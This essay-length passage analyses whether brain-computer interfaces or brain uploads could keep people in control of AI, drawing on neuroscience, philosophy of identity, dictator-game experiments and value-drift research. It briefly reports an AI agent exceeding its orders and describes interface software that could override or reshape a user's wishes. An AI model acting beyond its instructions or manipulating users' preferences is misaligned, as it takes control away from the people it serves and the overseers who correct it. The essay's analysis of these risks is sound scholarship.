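The table comes from their survey and shows that 10 bits a second is an approximate figure. Angle puts the rate at less than 50 in *The Speed of Human Thought, and Its Implications for Brain-Computer Interfaces*. He was writing for Paradromics, which promotes faster implants, so his acceptance of a limit this low is telling. Both figures are tiny compared with the roughly one billion bits a second that the senses take in.

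Zheng and Meister have some evidence that thought itself is slow, which counts against a reply Musk could make, that these rates reflect only slow hands and mouths. Their evidence comes from people who solve a Rubik's cube blindfolded. A competitor studies the cube, puts on the blindfold and then solves it from memory. The cube has about 2^65 possible arrangements, and a recent record holder memorised one in about 5.5 seconds, or about 12 bits a second. Hardly any of that time was spent moving. Competitors also tend to spend about as long looking as turning, which would be odd if their hands were the bottleneck. Zheng and Meister predict that Musk's brain would communicate with a computer at about 10 bits a second, and that a telephone would serve him just as well.

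Jiang (2026) points out in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* that all these measurements come from people using their natural bodies, so there could still be a faster stream of plans or meanings inside. Nobody has measured how fast it might be, but Jiang doubts that it is faster by orders of magnitude. Mammals' brains grew several thousandfold over evolution while their rhythms hardly changed, possibly because a brain has to keep time with muscles, which work at similar speeds in all mammals. If so, thinking itself may run at the body's pace, and a higher-bandwidth connection to the brain would not speed it up.

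Interfaces could still be useful despite the estimate, because bits measure how many alternatives a person chooses between, not how good the choice is. A judge who says "guilty" transmits one bit, though she may have taken a month to be sure. An interface that showed her the right document at the right moment could improve the verdict without raising her bit rate, although she would still think as slowly as before. This benefit is closer to what Buterin hopes for than to what Musk does, and it is a better reason to want an interface.

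### Who makes the decisions

How much that slowness costs depends on how often the machine has to wait for her. Suppose a job consists of steps that used to take equally long. People still do a fraction f of them at the old speed, and machines do the rest k times faster. Then

speed-up = 1/(f + (1 − f)/k).

If people do a tenth of the steps and machines do the rest 1,000 times faster, the whole job runs about 9.9 times faster (1/(0.1 + 0.0009)). Even infinitely fast machines would make it only 10 times faster.

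| Steps that people do | Speed-up of the whole job |
|---|---|
| half | 2 |
| a tenth | 9.9 |
| a hundredth | 91 |
| a thousandth | 500 |

The same arithmetic limited fast uploads that had to wait for ordinary computers, but here people cause the delay. A better interface can shorten that delay. If people spend half the time on their steps typing and reading, an interface that made both instantaneous would raise the speed-up from 9.9 to nearly 20. A rival who left people out altogether would still be about 50 times faster. An upload could escape the limit by running its own thinking faster, which a living brain can't do.

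Developers could also reduce the number of decisions that reach the person. Implants already depend on software that guesses what the user means, and Jiang expects such guessing to bring real gains. But he points out that a brain also contains much that its owner doesn't mean to express, such as a word she considered and rejected or an action she prepared and then called off. A device that reads more of the brain will pick up more of this, so she has to confirm what she wants to send, and the software has to wait while she does so at human speed. If it acts on its best guess instead, the software is making the decision, and making sure it decides as she would want is the alignment problem again.

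Sending signals into the brain adds another difficulty. Jiang thinks stimulation may help people learn by guiding how the brain rewires itself. A device that can do that might also change what they want, deliberately or by accident. The person would then agree with the machine more often, and nobody could easily tell whether the machine or the person had changed. Premise 4 is therefore as serious a concern for a two-way interface as for an upload.

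The best reply is that people can steer by setting aims, without approving each step. People already control their own bodies this way. Someone turning a Rubik's cube decides which face to turn, and the spinal cord, the cerebellum and the mechanism of the cube handle the rest. Jiang argues that this is how a slow stream of choices produces such rich behaviour, and most people would still say that the person solved the cube. Zheng and Meister likewise imagine a paralysed woman who tells her robot in three words to give her a sip of beer. Ten bits a second is plenty for setting aims. Over an eight-hour day it comes to 288,000 bits, or about 58,000 words of English, which is more than most heads of government need to run a country.

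The reply is right about bandwidth, but its point also makes the implant less important, because a person can set aims by talking. CHIP's *Neuralink połączył mózg człowieka ze sztuczną inteligencją. Pacjent zaczął nią sterować* (2026) describes a prototype that lets one Neuralink participant order Grok, an AI agent, to carry out tasks on a computer. This could be life-changing for someone who can't speak or type. But Grok has the same goals whether its orders come from a keyboard or a brain. Unlike a spinal cord, which has no plans of its own, an AI agent may go beyond its orders, as OpenAI found with GPT-6.1 Astra.

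A person who sets a machine's aims doesn't need it to be fully aligned with her values. It only has to do one limited job in the way she meant, and she can check the result before giving it another. This is a reasonable way to work with today's agents, but it gets harder as they speed up, because she still checks at human speed. If she checked once an hour on a machine that worked 1,000 times faster than she did, it would do about six weeks' work between checks.

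## Whether a copy starts out with the original's values

Suppose that Ann's upload matched her in every respect that affects what she thinks and does. Premise 3 may then seem too obvious to need testing, because the upload would have Ann's mind and therefore her values. Some supporters call it aligned by definition for this reason.

But even a perfect copy of Ann isn't guaranteed to do what she wants, what other people want, or what is right. Dearnaley (2023), in *3. Uploading*, complains that people assume humans must be aligned with human values because they have them. His counterexample is Stalin, whose perfect copy would share all of Stalin's values and be a disaster for nearly everyone else. Even Ann can't be sure that her upload will do what she wants, since she may still be alive and both may want the same thing for themselves.

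### What Wyeth claims

Wyeth is mainly interested in whether an upload would be on its original's side. In *Alignment as uploading with more steps*, he treats uploading as proof that a weaker mind can have a stronger one aligned with it, because someone could scan a person and run the copy faster. He suspects that there is essentially no other way to do it. He divides the idea into four claims:

- Weak upload sufficiency: a typical upload cares at least a little about its original.
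- Strong upload sufficiency: an upload and its original can be almost perfectly aligned. The upload could even serve what the original wanted before the scan, without giving its own welfare any special weight.
- Weak upload necessity: it is very hard in practice to build a mind that is smarter than a person and aligned with her, unless it is built around an emulation of her.
- Strong upload necessity: nobody can build a perfectly aligned successor that is not an emulation.

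Wyeth is confident of weak sufficiency. He expects that an upload that gained control of the world would protect its original, try to improve the original's life, and not want any later version of itself to take the original apart for raw materials. His reasons come mostly from introspection. He says that he cares about future versions of himself roughly equally, whatever they are made of, that his upload would feel sentimental about him, and that both would still want to protect his family and save the world. He allows that an upload might turn on its original if someone ran it 10,000 times faster than everything around it until it went insane. Otherwise he has seen no solid argument against the claim, and he doesn't defend it further. His prediction of his own feelings is rather weak evidence about typical uploads.

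If he is right about typical uploads, though, an upload that cared only a little about its original could still benefit her greatly. The world economy produces very roughly $100 trillion a year. An upload that controlled all of it and spent a millionth on its original would give her $100 million a year. If it divided the same sum among eight billion people, each would get about a cent. Weak sufficiency could therefore make uploading very good for originals while doing almost nothing for anyone else.

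Wyeth thinks strong sufficiency is approximately true of some people but not of everyone. A torturer could turn almost any upload against its original, but Wyeth expects that to be rare. Ordinary self-interest is a more common problem. An upload whose original made it work constantly for no reward might try to escape and take over the original's life, which it would remember as its own. Wyeth says he would never exploit his upload, and he half-seriously avoids squashing bugs as practice for not turning against himself. But he grants that no law of nature makes people cooperate with their uploads. He also expects near-perfect alignment to weaken as the upload and the original live apart, which is a problem for premise 4.

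Wyeth is more confident that an aligned superintelligence would need an emulation of a person than that an emulation would be enough. Developers could train an AI to work out what a woman wants by watching her, a method called cooperative inverse reinforcement learning. The AI wouldn't need to know how she bends her wrist when she flosses, but Wyeth suspects it would eventually need a full emulation of her to predict what she would want in many unfamiliar situations. A commenter objected that any powerful program that dealt with her would model her accurately, whether or not its goal was to help her. Wyeth replied that having a model of someone is different from making it central to every decision. This is a fair reply, but it doesn't show that an aligned AI would need the whole model. If a much simpler summary of her wishes were enough, uploading might still be a good way to get an aligned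 superintelligence, but it would not be the only way.

People who care about each other without being copies seem to be counterexamples to the claim that alignment requires a copy. Wyeth answers that parents seem aligned with their children partly because they teach the children to share their values, and that close friends are aligned to the extent that each can simulate the other. A selfless altruist is a harder case for him, because other altruists might serve her aims as well as her own upload would. He accepts this as a possible counterexample, though he suspects that each altruist would build a slightly different ideal world.

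None of the four claims is that an upload would be aligned with humanity. Wyeth doesn't believe "human values" exist as a single thing, and he advocates only aligning one mind with one person.

### When "I" means two people

A value is indexical if it refers to the person who holds it. Ann may want people to survive, which is not indexical, and she may also want to survive, which is. If a copy of Ann has both wishes, it wants people to survive, as she does, but its wish to survive is about itself rather than Ann.

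Suppose Ann owns a house, has $400,000 in the bank, and has the goal "that I live well". Technicians scan her brain without harming her, and her upload wakes up the next day. The goal has been copied perfectly, but "I" now means the upload when the upload thinks it, and still means Ann when Ann does. Both remember buying the house and saving the money. Ann needs the money for her old age, but the upload needs it to pay for computing and would spend it all in 20 hours at $20,000 an hour, the lowest running cost in the 2026 memo on emulation and AI.

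Other wishes survive copying better.

| What Ann wanted before the scan | Do Ann and her upload still want the same outcome? |
|---|---|
| That nobody wipes out humanity | Yes |
| That my daughter is safe | Yes, though both may want to be the one who looks after her |
| That someone cures malaria | Yes |
| That I am the one who cures malaria | No |
| That I live well | No, and they will compete if money is short |

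Suppose the upload gives weight s to its own life and weight t to Ann's. It will spend a dollar on Ann instead of itself only if

t × (good the dollar does Ann) > s × (good the dollar does the upload).

Weak sufficiency requires only that t be greater than zero. If t is a hundredth of s, the upload will give up a dollar only when the dollar would do Ann more than a hundred times as much good as it would do the upload. Strong sufficiency requires much more. Ann and her upload would agree about everything if each cared as much about the other as about herself, or if the upload gave its own life no special weight and cared about Ann's life as much as she does.

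No one can learn t in advance from a scan. Ann has never had a copy, so she has never had to decide how much to care about one, and she could easily be wrong about how she would feel. Making the copy more faithful would not help either, because Ann cares about her own life and an accurate copy would care about its own.

She could reduce the conflict by settling the terms before the scan. At that point she may feel that she doesn't know which of the two she will wake up as, which gives her a selfish reason to divide the money fairly. Afterwards both will remember agreeing, but each will know which one she is, so the agreement will depend on their consciences or on a court that can still make the upload obey. The court would also have to decide who owns what. Chalmers finds it natural to say that the original keeps the possessions and friends, while the copy presumably has some rights of its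 own. Dearnaley would have the original and all her copies share one person's rights, under rules that someone still has to write.

A destructive scan avoids the dispute over the house because only the upload is left to claim it. But the upload then has no original to care about, so sufficiency no longer protects anyone. The dispute returns as soon as the upload copies itself to get more work done.

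Wyeth expects most people's values to refer to themselves to some extent, as his own do. He wants to spend the next ten thousand years solving mathematical problems, and would not be content for someone else to solve them. He says uploading can satisfy a wish like that only if it is possible to "re-center" the person's values on the upload, which can fail when the values are highly indexical. In the comments, Wei Dai, a cryptographer who writes about philosophical problems in AI alignment, asked him about people who want power for themselves and not for a copy, and who would therefore see their uploads as rivals. Wei Dai also asked about people who would be happy for a friendly AI to take over and look after everyone, and who would have no particular reason to want that AI to be an upload.

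### Whether the upload would be the person

Whether Ann's upload is really Ann matters little for preventing a catastrophe. If she would work hard to stop a dangerous AI, so would a mind with the same values, and the people it saved would be just as safe even if it were a different person. But many supporters also want people to keep shaping the future themselves. If the upload is a different person, Ann has not become a superintelligence herself, but has been succeeded by one or has to live alongside it.

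Chalmers begins his case for survival with gradual uploading. In his example, surgeons replace 1 per cent of Dave's brain each month with circuits that do the same job, so after 100 months his brain is entirely artificial. After the first replacement, he is presumably still Dave. If each month's Dave is the same person as the previous month's, the last is the same person as the first. Someone who denies this must say either that one small replacement killed him or that he died gradually. Both answers are awkward, because ordinary brains also lose cells and replace their matter over the years.

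Chalmers then speeds the process up, arguing that if Dave can survive it over several years, it is hard to see why he couldn't survive it over hours, minutes or seconds. At the limit, the surgeons replace everything at once, which is instant destructive uploading. A critic can reply that Dave survives because of the intermediate stages. Most people would say a ship is still the same ship after its crew replaces the planks one by one, but would call a duplicate built from scratch a new ship.

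This reasoning conflicts with the argument that an upload must be a copy because the original could have stayed alive beside it. Chalmers leans towards thinking that people would survive destructive uploading, but is unsure enough that he would hesitate to try it. He would gladly upload gradually if his only alternative were an increasingly slow biological life, but researchers are working towards destructive scans.

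Philosophers are split over a similar case, a teleporter that destroys a person and builds an exact duplicate from new matter. In a 2009 survey that Chalmers cites, 38 per cent accepted or leaned towards the view that the traveller survives, and 31 per cent thought the traveller dies. In a 2020 survey of a broader group, 35 per cent thought the traveller survives and 40 per cent thought the traveller dies.

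In his 1984 book *Reasons and Persons*, Derek Parfit argued that a person can have what matters in survival even if no future person is identical to them. If surgeons put the two halves of a woman's brain into two new bodies, and both patients woke up with her memories and character, they couldn't both be identical to her, because they wouldn't be identical to each other. Yet it would be odd to treat this as an ordinary death, since either patient alone would have seemed to be her. Parfit concluded that what matters is a relation he called R, roughly the continuation of a person's psychology through the right kind of cause. The woman can have this relation to both patients.

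Chalmers considers this the best reply for people who believe they would survive uploading. If the reply is right, Ann can have what matters in survival even if she and her upload are two people. But it doesn't settle which of them gets the house, since both would continue the life of the woman who bought it and each would still want to live well.

The philosopher Susan Schneider rejects the whole project. "You wouldn't be conscious, and it wouldn't be you," she told Nautilus, adding that uploading would be suicide. She opposes a view she calls patternism, on which a mind is a kind of program and a person survives wherever the program continues. A thousand computers could run the same program without all being one person, which is a serious problem for that view. A person's pattern may be necessary for being that person without being sufficient. In another Nautilus article, Schneider warns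 that people who enhance their brains may end their own lives without knowing it, so her objection also applies to some kinds of augmentation.

If she is right, uploading ten researchers would kill them. The plan might still work, because their uploads could do the same research whether or not they were conscious. Uploading everyone destructively would kill everyone and leave the world to machines with no experiences, which is close to the catastrophe people hoped to prevent. A plan for everyone to keep up with AI by uploading therefore depends heavily on questions about consciousness and identity that a small research project could leave open.

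### How people behave when nobody can stop them

Most people will not be the first to be uploaded, if they are uploaded at all, so they have more reason to ask how Ann's upload would treat strangers. Dearnaley argues that having human desires is very different from being aligned with other people's desires. If humans were aligned with one another, he says, they would never have needed locks or police. He grants that most people have a conscience and some sense of fairness, which makes them less dangerous than an AI that cares only about making paperclips. But a fully aligned mind would have no selfish desires and would want to survive only to go on helping, which is more selfless than even very good parents are toward their children.

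A person can also be dangerous without being selfish or cruel. One of Wyeth's commenters mentioned distant ancestors who already had freedom of worship but left to found communities where nobody was allowed to disagree. A perfect upload of one of them might sincerely believe it was saving people by controlling what they thought.

Uploads may not become kinder as they become more intelligent. Fox and Shulman (2010), in *Superintelligence does not imply benevolence*, consider three reasons an intelligent mind might be kind: kindness benefits it, it has developed a lasting disposition to be kind, or it values human welfare for its own sake. They argue that an AI's makers can't rely on any of these unless they deliberately design the AI to be benevolent. According to Cannon (2010), in *Can non-benevolent super-intelligence persist?*, Fox said in a talk that kindness motivated by its benefits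 depends on others' ability to monitor, punish and reward. People may be unable to monitor, punish or reward a superintelligence. A mind that doesn't already value human welfare also has little reason to start, because a new goal would compete with its existing ones.

Their argument is weaker against uploads than against an AI with arbitrary goals. Like such an AI, an upload has less reason to fear punishment as it grows more powerful, but it starts with whatever kindness its original had. The important question is how much of a typical person's decency would remain if she had nothing to gain from it.

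Economists study this with the dictator game. One player, the dictator, receives some money and decides how much to give another player, usually an anonymous stranger, who can't refuse or retaliate. *Dictator games* (Engel, 2011) combined the results of more than a hundred such experiments. On average, dictators gave away about 28 per cent of the money. About 36 per cent gave nothing, 17 per cent split the money equally, and 5 per cent gave it all away. Those who gave anything therefore gave roughly 44 per cent on average.

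These figures are better than a cynic would predict, but the average is misleading if a single upload is in charge, because strangers would then depend on that upload's character. If people behaved with great power as they do in these games, a ruler chosen at random would have more than a one in three chance of giving everyone else nothing. A group of ten people chosen at random would have about a 99 per cent chance of including at least one who gave nothing.

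The usual rules of the game also make people look kinder than they are, because the meanest thing a dictator can do is keep all the money. Some experimenters also let the dictator take money from the other player, an option a superintelligent upload would nearly always have. Zhang and Ortmann rechecked Engel's analysis in 2014 and found it robust with one important exception: the option to take significantly reduces giving. Keeping everything may feel less mean when a player could have done something worse.

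It would be unwise to infer much more from the games. The players usually divide a small sum that the experimenter has just given them, and they know that someone is studying them. People might be much less generous with a fortune, because each share would cost them more. They might also be more generous if they already had everything they wanted, as a very powerful upload might. The games hardly test for cruelty. The stranger also never threatens the dictator, whereas real rulers often fear the people they rule. The games also can't show how holding power for years changes someone, which bears on premise 4, because each decision takes only a few minutes.

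In the games, many people give something to strangers who can do nothing for them, while a superintelligence with arbitrary goals would give those strangers nothing. A random person's upload would therefore be a safer ruler than that AI, though much less safe than an AI truly aligned with everyone.

Dearnaley nevertheless believes that uploading without aligned AI would be more dangerous than AI without uploading. He thinks only an aligned superintelligence could stop enhanced uploads from exploiting everyone else. This seems to conflict with his view that people are less badly misaligned than a paperclip maximiser, unless he expects developers to have a reasonable chance of building an AI with "the morals of an angel". He says giving an upload such morals would be technically harder, and someone would also have to persuade all the uploads to accept the change. Wyeth has never seen a convincing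 plan for aligning an AI except uploading. He and Dearnaley therefore disagree about uploading largely because they disagree about how likely developers are to align AI without it.

A commenter on Dearnaley's essay suggested, as a compromise, uploading someone and then editing, monitoring and controlling the upload until it was better aligned than the original person. Neuroscientists could read and change everything in the emulated brain, and they know more about brains than about an unfamiliar artificial network. The commenter admitted that this would mean enslaving and experimenting on a human mind, and would accept it only if humanity's survival were at stake. The compromise would also give up the main attraction of uploading, because someone would again have to decide what a powerful mind should value and find a way to make it hold those values.

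### Whether an upload could work out what it values

Ann's upload might be thoroughly decent and still not know what it should want. Like most people, Ann has wishes that conflict and principles she has never thought through. Wyeth would run her mind to find out what she really values, but he isn't sure even her own thinking would always lead to a single answer.

Wei Dai suggested in the comments on *Alignment as uploading with more steps* that there may be facts about how to make muddled wishes consistent. If so, discovering them would take philosophical skill, and many people may lack the skill or the interest. Their uploads would lack it too, so a perfectly aligned successor for those people might have to be something other than an upload. Wei Dai thought it risky to base a plan on any assumption about whether such facts exist, because philosophers disagree widely about such questions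 and are unlikely to settle them in time. In a 2020 survey of philosophers, 62 per cent leaned towards moral realism, the view that there are moral facts, and 26 per cent leaned against it.

Wyeth replied that it would be enough if some uploads succeeded. Many people already fail to work out what they should want, and he didn't see why uploading would make this worse. At most, he said, somebody should choose the first few batches of uploads for their philosophical competence, so that a mistake doesn't become permanent.

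Copying doesn't make Ann any worse at philosophy, as he says, but her mistakes now affect a few people, and a powerful upload's could affect everyone. Wei Dai worried that some people might do terrible things with the resources of entire stars or galaxies, and that others would merely waste most of the future's potential value. Wyeth shared the first worry and hoped that good government among uploads would prevent such acts. He cared much less about losing 10 or 20 per cent of the future's potential value. "I'm trying not to die here," he wrote, adding that he doesn't believe in correct values. Wei Dai answered that this makes things worse, because without correct values even "not dying" is poorly defined. An AI that cared about people just enough to keep them in a comfortable zoo would also keep them alive.

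They are partly judging uploading by different goals. If the goal is to stop an AI from killing everyone, an upload needs little philosophy, because Ann can know that she doesn't want everyone dead without working out what the best possible future would be. Her upload's philosophical ability matters a great deal if the goal is a future that people would still endorse after much more thought. Wei Dai would prefer to pause AI for several decades, enhance human intelligence, and learn how to solve philosophical problems reliably before building a superintelligence. He thought that uploading carefully selected people also seemed "somewhat ok albeit a lot scarier". He feared, among other things, that selfish values might turn out to be the correct ones, or the ones that minds tend to reach on reflection, in which case reasoning well could make an upload worse for everyone else.

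## How values change as uploads speed up, edit themselves and compete

Premise 4 requires an upload to keep its values, but even one that starts with exactly Ann's values may not do so. Value drift is change over time in what a mind, or a population of minds, cares about. A very long life, power, isolation or a change to the brain could cause it. Competition can also change what most uploads care about without changing the values of any individual upload.

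### Decades in a fortnight

One of Wyeth's commenters was fairly sure that his values had changed over the past ten years, and concluded that a copy running much faster than him would soon diverge from him. How soon depends on how much people's values change in a year of life.

Psychologists ask the same people the same questions years apart and correlate the answers. A correlation of 1 means that people keep their places relative to one another, so those who cared most about security still do. A correlation of 0 means that the old answers are useless for predicting the new ones. Suppose that the correlation over one year is 0.98 and that the loss compounds. After t years the correlation is 0.98^t, which falls to one half when

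t = ln 0.5 / ln 0.98 ≈ 34 years.

An upload with a speed-up factor of 1,000 would live through those 34 years in about 12 days. At Hanson's factor of 260, the same years would take about seven weeks. At a factor of five, the highest forecast for the hardware in the 2026 memo on emulation, they would take nearly seven years.

A correlation of one half doesn't mean that Ann has lost half her values. She may care less about tradition than she used to, compared with other people, and still be horrified by murder. The measure also misses changes that everybody shares. If all uploads grew fonder of power by the same amount, the correlation would stay at 1.

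The figure of 0.98 is close to what one large survey suggests. *Individual and generational value change in an adult population* (Leijen, van Herk and Bardi, 2022) followed 1,599 Dutch people, aged 16 to 84 at the start, for 12 years. Averaged over nine values, the correlation was 0.532 between the first two surveys, a year apart, and 0.441 between the first and the last. Survey answers are noisy, so the one-year correlation would be well below 1 even if nobody's values had changed. If the noise stayed the same throughout, dividing the second correlation by the first removes it. The result is 0.83 over the remaining 11 years, or about 0.983 a year.

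But the loss may not keep compounding. If part of what Ann values is permanent, the correlation after t years might instead be 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.95^t. This also gives 0.98 after one year, but it never falls below 0.6.

| Subjective years | Correlation if the loss compounds | Correlation if it levels off at 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| 12 | 0.78 | 0.82 |
| 34 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| 100 | 0.13 | 0.60 |
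| 520 | below 0.001 | 0.60 |

The last row is a two-year project at a factor of 260. On the first curve, knowing Ann's values at the start would tell us almost nothing about her upload's values at the end. On the second, nearly all the change would happen in the first century, so if the upload was safe to run for a hundred years, it would be safe to run for another thousand. Yet the curves differ by only about 0.03 after 12 years, so we could hardly tell them apart even with a 12-year survey.

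Vaisey and Kiley (2021), in *A Model-Based Method for Detecting Persistent Cultural Change Using Panel Data*, looked directly for a permanent part in people's answers to an American survey. Each person was interviewed three times, about two years apart. If changes of mind last, people's third answers should resemble their second answers more than their first. If people only vary around a fixed baseline, the first and second answers should predict the third equally well. They tested 183 questions, most of them in three separate groups of people, which gave 536 cases. A fixed baseline fitted better in 71 per cent of cases and lasting change in 16 per cent. The rest were inconclusive.

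This is good evidence for the second curve, but only over four years. *Change in personal culture over the life course* (2023) reports that lasting changes are small compared with the stable differences between people, but that they do occur and continue throughout life. The first curve requires only small lasting changes. Research on people's appetite for risk gives some support to the second curve. In *A systematic review and meta-analyses of the temporal stability and convergent validity*, Bagaïni, Liu and colleagues (2025) combined data on 579,114 people and separated random error, real change and the speed of that change. They found some change but also long-term stability.

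The answer also depends on what researchers measure. Implicit motives are wants that people may not report, such as a need for power, and researchers usually infer them from stories people make up about pictures. The review *Stability of and Changes in Implicit Motives* gives projected correlations of 0.71 after one day and 0.25 after ten years. By the same arithmetic as before, the correlation would keep about 0.90 of its value each year and halve in less than seven years, or in about two and a half days at a speedup of 1,000. These tests are much noisier than most questionnaires, and the figures come from a fitted curve. Still, if Ann's conduct in power depended more on such motives than on her stated principles, the Dutch survey would overstate how stable she is.

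All these people also had human brains that aged normally. *Life-Course Transitions and Political Orientations* (Keskintürk, 2024) describes the idea that early life is a "sensitive window", after which people become much harder to change. The surveys fit this fairly well. Over 12 years the average correlation was 0.340 for the youngest Dutch generation and 0.465 for the baby boomers. *Are values stable throughout adulthood?* (Smallenbroek, Stanciu and colleagues, 2023) found that values kept changing up to about age 40 in two German panels of 18 and 26 years. An upload might be able to reopen the window. If Ann's upload made its synapses change more readily so that it could learn languages as easily as a child does, its values might also become as changeable as a child's.

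Human values seem to change in a reassuring direction with age, but uploads may not change the same way. Smallenbroek and Stanciu (2024), in *Age and gender differences in the value development of Dutch adults*, studied 10,860 people and found that universalism, a concern for the welfare of everyone and of nature, became relatively more important throughout adult life. The German panels showed people caring less about success and power as they aged. Psychologists think people become more sociable partly because they take on roles such as parent or colleague, and partly because they sense that life is ending. An upload that never ages and works too fast for any child or colleague to keep up may have neither reason to change this way.

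How much an upload's values change may also depend on how much happens to it. Vaisey and Kiley suspect that lasting changes of mind mostly follow major public events, and very few of those happen in two weeks. An upload that spent 34 subjective years alone with a mathematical problem might change less than a person who lived through a war. But a whole society of fast uploads could go through 34 years of politics in the same two weeks.

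### Power and isolation

People who hold power hear less criticism and face fewer consequences for ignoring it, so they may gradually stop caring what others think. The evidence from historical rulers is inconclusive, because many tyrants fought hard to gain power and so may have been ruthless already.

The best-known experiment is very weak evidence. In 1971 the psychologist Philip Zimbardo assigned students to be guards or prisoners in a mock prison at Stanford University. He ended it after six days because the guards had become abusive. In 2019 Thibault Le Texier used archival records to show that the organisers had coached the guards to be harsh. When Stephen Reicher and Alexander Haslam ran a similar study with the BBC, the guards were uneasy about using their power and the prisoners overthrew them.

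Several later findings also failed when other researchers repeated the studies. In 2006 Adam Galinsky and colleagues asked people to remember a time when they had power over someone, then to draw a letter E on their own foreheads. These people more often drew it so that it read correctly to themselves but backwards to anyone looking, suggesting that power had made them overlook other points of view. Many Labs 3, a large replication project published in 2016, found essentially no effect. A 2010 study of 42 people reported that standing in a powerful pose raised testosterone and made them take more risks. In 2015 Eva Ranehill and colleagues tried it with 200 people, who felt more powerful but showed no increase in testosterone or risk-taking.

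Two experiments that Samuel Bendahan and colleagues reported in 2015 came closer to giving an upload power. Leaders divided real money between themselves and their followers, and could enrich themselves by making the group as a whole poorer. They did this more often when they had more followers and more options to choose from. Honest people did it less at first, but honesty did not protect them from the effect of power over time, which is discouraging for anyone who hopes to solve the problem by uploading someone of good character. A 2012 paper by Katherine DeCelles and colleagues is more hopeful. It found that power made people more selfish if being moral mattered little to their sense of who they were, but less selfish if it mattered a lot. Nobody has followed the same people for decades, and both sets of experiments involved far less power than an upload might have.

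Running fast isolates an upload even when nobody locks it up. If Ann's upload ran 1,000 times faster than she does, an hour's conversation with her would take it nearly six weeks. A critic of uploading imagines an upload that moves everyone into a hive mind, partly because talking to people at one word a week had become so boring. The upload could talk to other uploads instead, but if a small group talked only among themselves, nobody outside would be there to notice if all their values drifted in the same direction.

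Studies of confinement give mixed results. Psychiatrists have described prisoners in solitary confinement who became paranoid or began to hallucinate. But when researchers in Colorado followed about 250 prisoners for a year, those in isolation did not on average deteriorate more than the others, though critics of solitary confinement dispute this result. A crew of researchers may be a better comparison. In 2010 and 2011, six men spent 520 days sealed in a mock spacecraft in Moscow. Mathias Basner and colleagues reported that two accounted for 85 per cent of the conflicts that the crew noticed, one had depressive symptoms in most weeks, and two showed no distress or disturbed behaviour.

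These studies mostly measured distress rather than values, though a desperate upload could be dangerous even if its values hadn't changed. They suggest that people differ widely in how they respond to isolation, so it would be wise to test how someone copes with it before giving their upload any power. Such a test could safely last a year or two, but hardly the centuries that a fast upload might spend with the same few companions.

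### Changes to the brain itself

An upload that edits its brain to concentrate for longer may change its values by accident, because the same circuits can serve both. Dopamine agonists, which doctors prescribe for the movement problems of Parkinson's disease, can have a similar side effect. In a 2010 study of 3,090 patients, Daniel Weintraub and colleagues found that 17 per cent of those taking the drugs had a problem such as compulsive gambling, shopping or eating, compared with 7 per cent of the others.

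Deep brain stimulation is closer to editing a chosen part of the brain. Surgeons implant electrodes that deliver electrical pulses, most often to treat Parkinson's disease. Some philosophers feared that this would turn patients into different people. According to *Proceedings of the Seventh Annual Deep Brain Stimulation Think Tank*, most publications on the subject were not based on data.

The data on deep brain stimulation are more encouraging than the fears about it. *A Patient-Centered Perspective on Changes in Personal Characteristics After Deep Brain Stimulation* describes 49 patients who named the traits they most feared losing. After the operation, both the patients and their caregivers rated those traits as stronger than before. *Pragmatism and the Importance of Interdisciplinary Teams in Investigating Personality Changes* reports no significant change in patients' values, as measured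 by the activities they preferred. According to the review *Caregivers' burden and deep brain stimulation for Parkinson disease*, some families report that the treatment brought back the person they had known before the illness.

But doctors choose these patients carefully, target movement and adjust the pulses if something goes wrong. Wilt, Merner and colleagues (2021), in *Does Personality Change Follow Deep Brain Stimulation in Parkinson's Disease Patients?*, also point to a lack of randomised trials. So the evidence suggests that a small, supervised and reversible change can leave values unchanged, but an upload trying to become a superintelligence would want much larger changes.

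Damage to the front of the brain can do far more harm. Frontotemporal dementia provides better evidence of this than the usual example, Phineas Gage, a railway foreman whose friends said he was "no longer Gage" after an iron rod went through his skull in 1848. Writers have exaggerated Gage's case, and he later worked for years as a stagecoach driver. Patients with frontotemporal dementia often lose their tact and concern for others while their memories are still fairly good. In 2015 Nina Strohminger and Shaun Nichols surveyed 248 relatives of people with this disease, Alzheimer's disease or ALS. Relatives were most likely to feel that a patient had become a different person if the patient's moral character had changed, and memory loss mattered much less. An upload could likewise remember all of Ann's life but lack her moral character.

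Unlike these patients, an upload could refuse the change. If it loves Ann's daughter, it has a strong reason to reject any edit that would make it stop loving her. This ability to refuse is the best reason to expect an upload to keep its values while it improves itself, but it only protects against effects the upload can foresee. Edits also add up. Suppose each edit leaves a correlation of 0.999 between the upload's values before and after it. No single edit would worry anybody, but after 1,000 of them the correlation with the original values would be about 0.37. The upload would also be judging each new edit by values that earlier edits had changed.

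### Selection among copies

Values can drift across a whole population even if every upload keeps its own. Suppose that 1 per cent of uploads belong to a variant that leaves 5 per cent more copies than the others in each round of copying. They might simply mind being copied less, or take fewer holidays and so be able to pay for more computers. There is one of them for every 99 others at the start, and this ratio grows by a factor of 1.05 each round. After n rounds it is

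1.05^n / 99.

The variant becomes the majority once this passes 1, which happens after 95 rounds, or about three months at one round a day. After 189 rounds, it makes up more than 99 per cent of the population. Every copy is perfect and no single mind has changed, so comparing each upload with the person it came from would reveal nothing wrong.

| Advantage per round | Rounds to a majority, starting from 1% | Rounds to a majority, starting from one in a million |
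|---|---|---|
| 1% | 462 | 1,389 |
| 5% | 95 | 284 |
| 20% | 26 | 76 |

The second column of results suggests that screening would do little to prevent this, because making the variant 10,000 times rarer only triples the time it needs.

Selection on values already happens among people. Bostrom (2009) gives the example of the Hutterites, a religious group that opposes birth control. Many members leave, but the group keeps growing because its women have nine children on average. But 95 human generations of 25 years each would take almost 2,400 years, and the world would change many times in that period. The model assumes that the advantage lasts for all 95 rounds, and it might not. A love of accountancy would be less of an advantage once most uploads were accountants. A willingness to be copied is more worrying, because it helps the variant spread whatever the economy needs.

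Employers could speed this up by choosing whom to copy. *Superintelligence 18*, an online summary of part of Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, mentions that they would probably select people who like working. Such selection might lead to a scenario Bostrom described in *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004), in which nearly everyone left does dull, intense work without a break, because anyone who stops to joke, dance or bring up children falls behind. They may still be conscious, but they have lost most of what made their lives worth living.

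In his other scenario, uploads learn to separate abilities such as arithmetic from the rest of a mind and connect them to other people's minds. A competitive upload stops doing its own arithmetic and rents a module for it, then rents one for language, and finally one that reads its goals and makes its personal decisions. Uploads who prefer to think for themselves work less efficiently and lose out to those who rent. The result could be a rich and clever civilisation of connected modules in which nothing is conscious and nobody benefits from the wealth.

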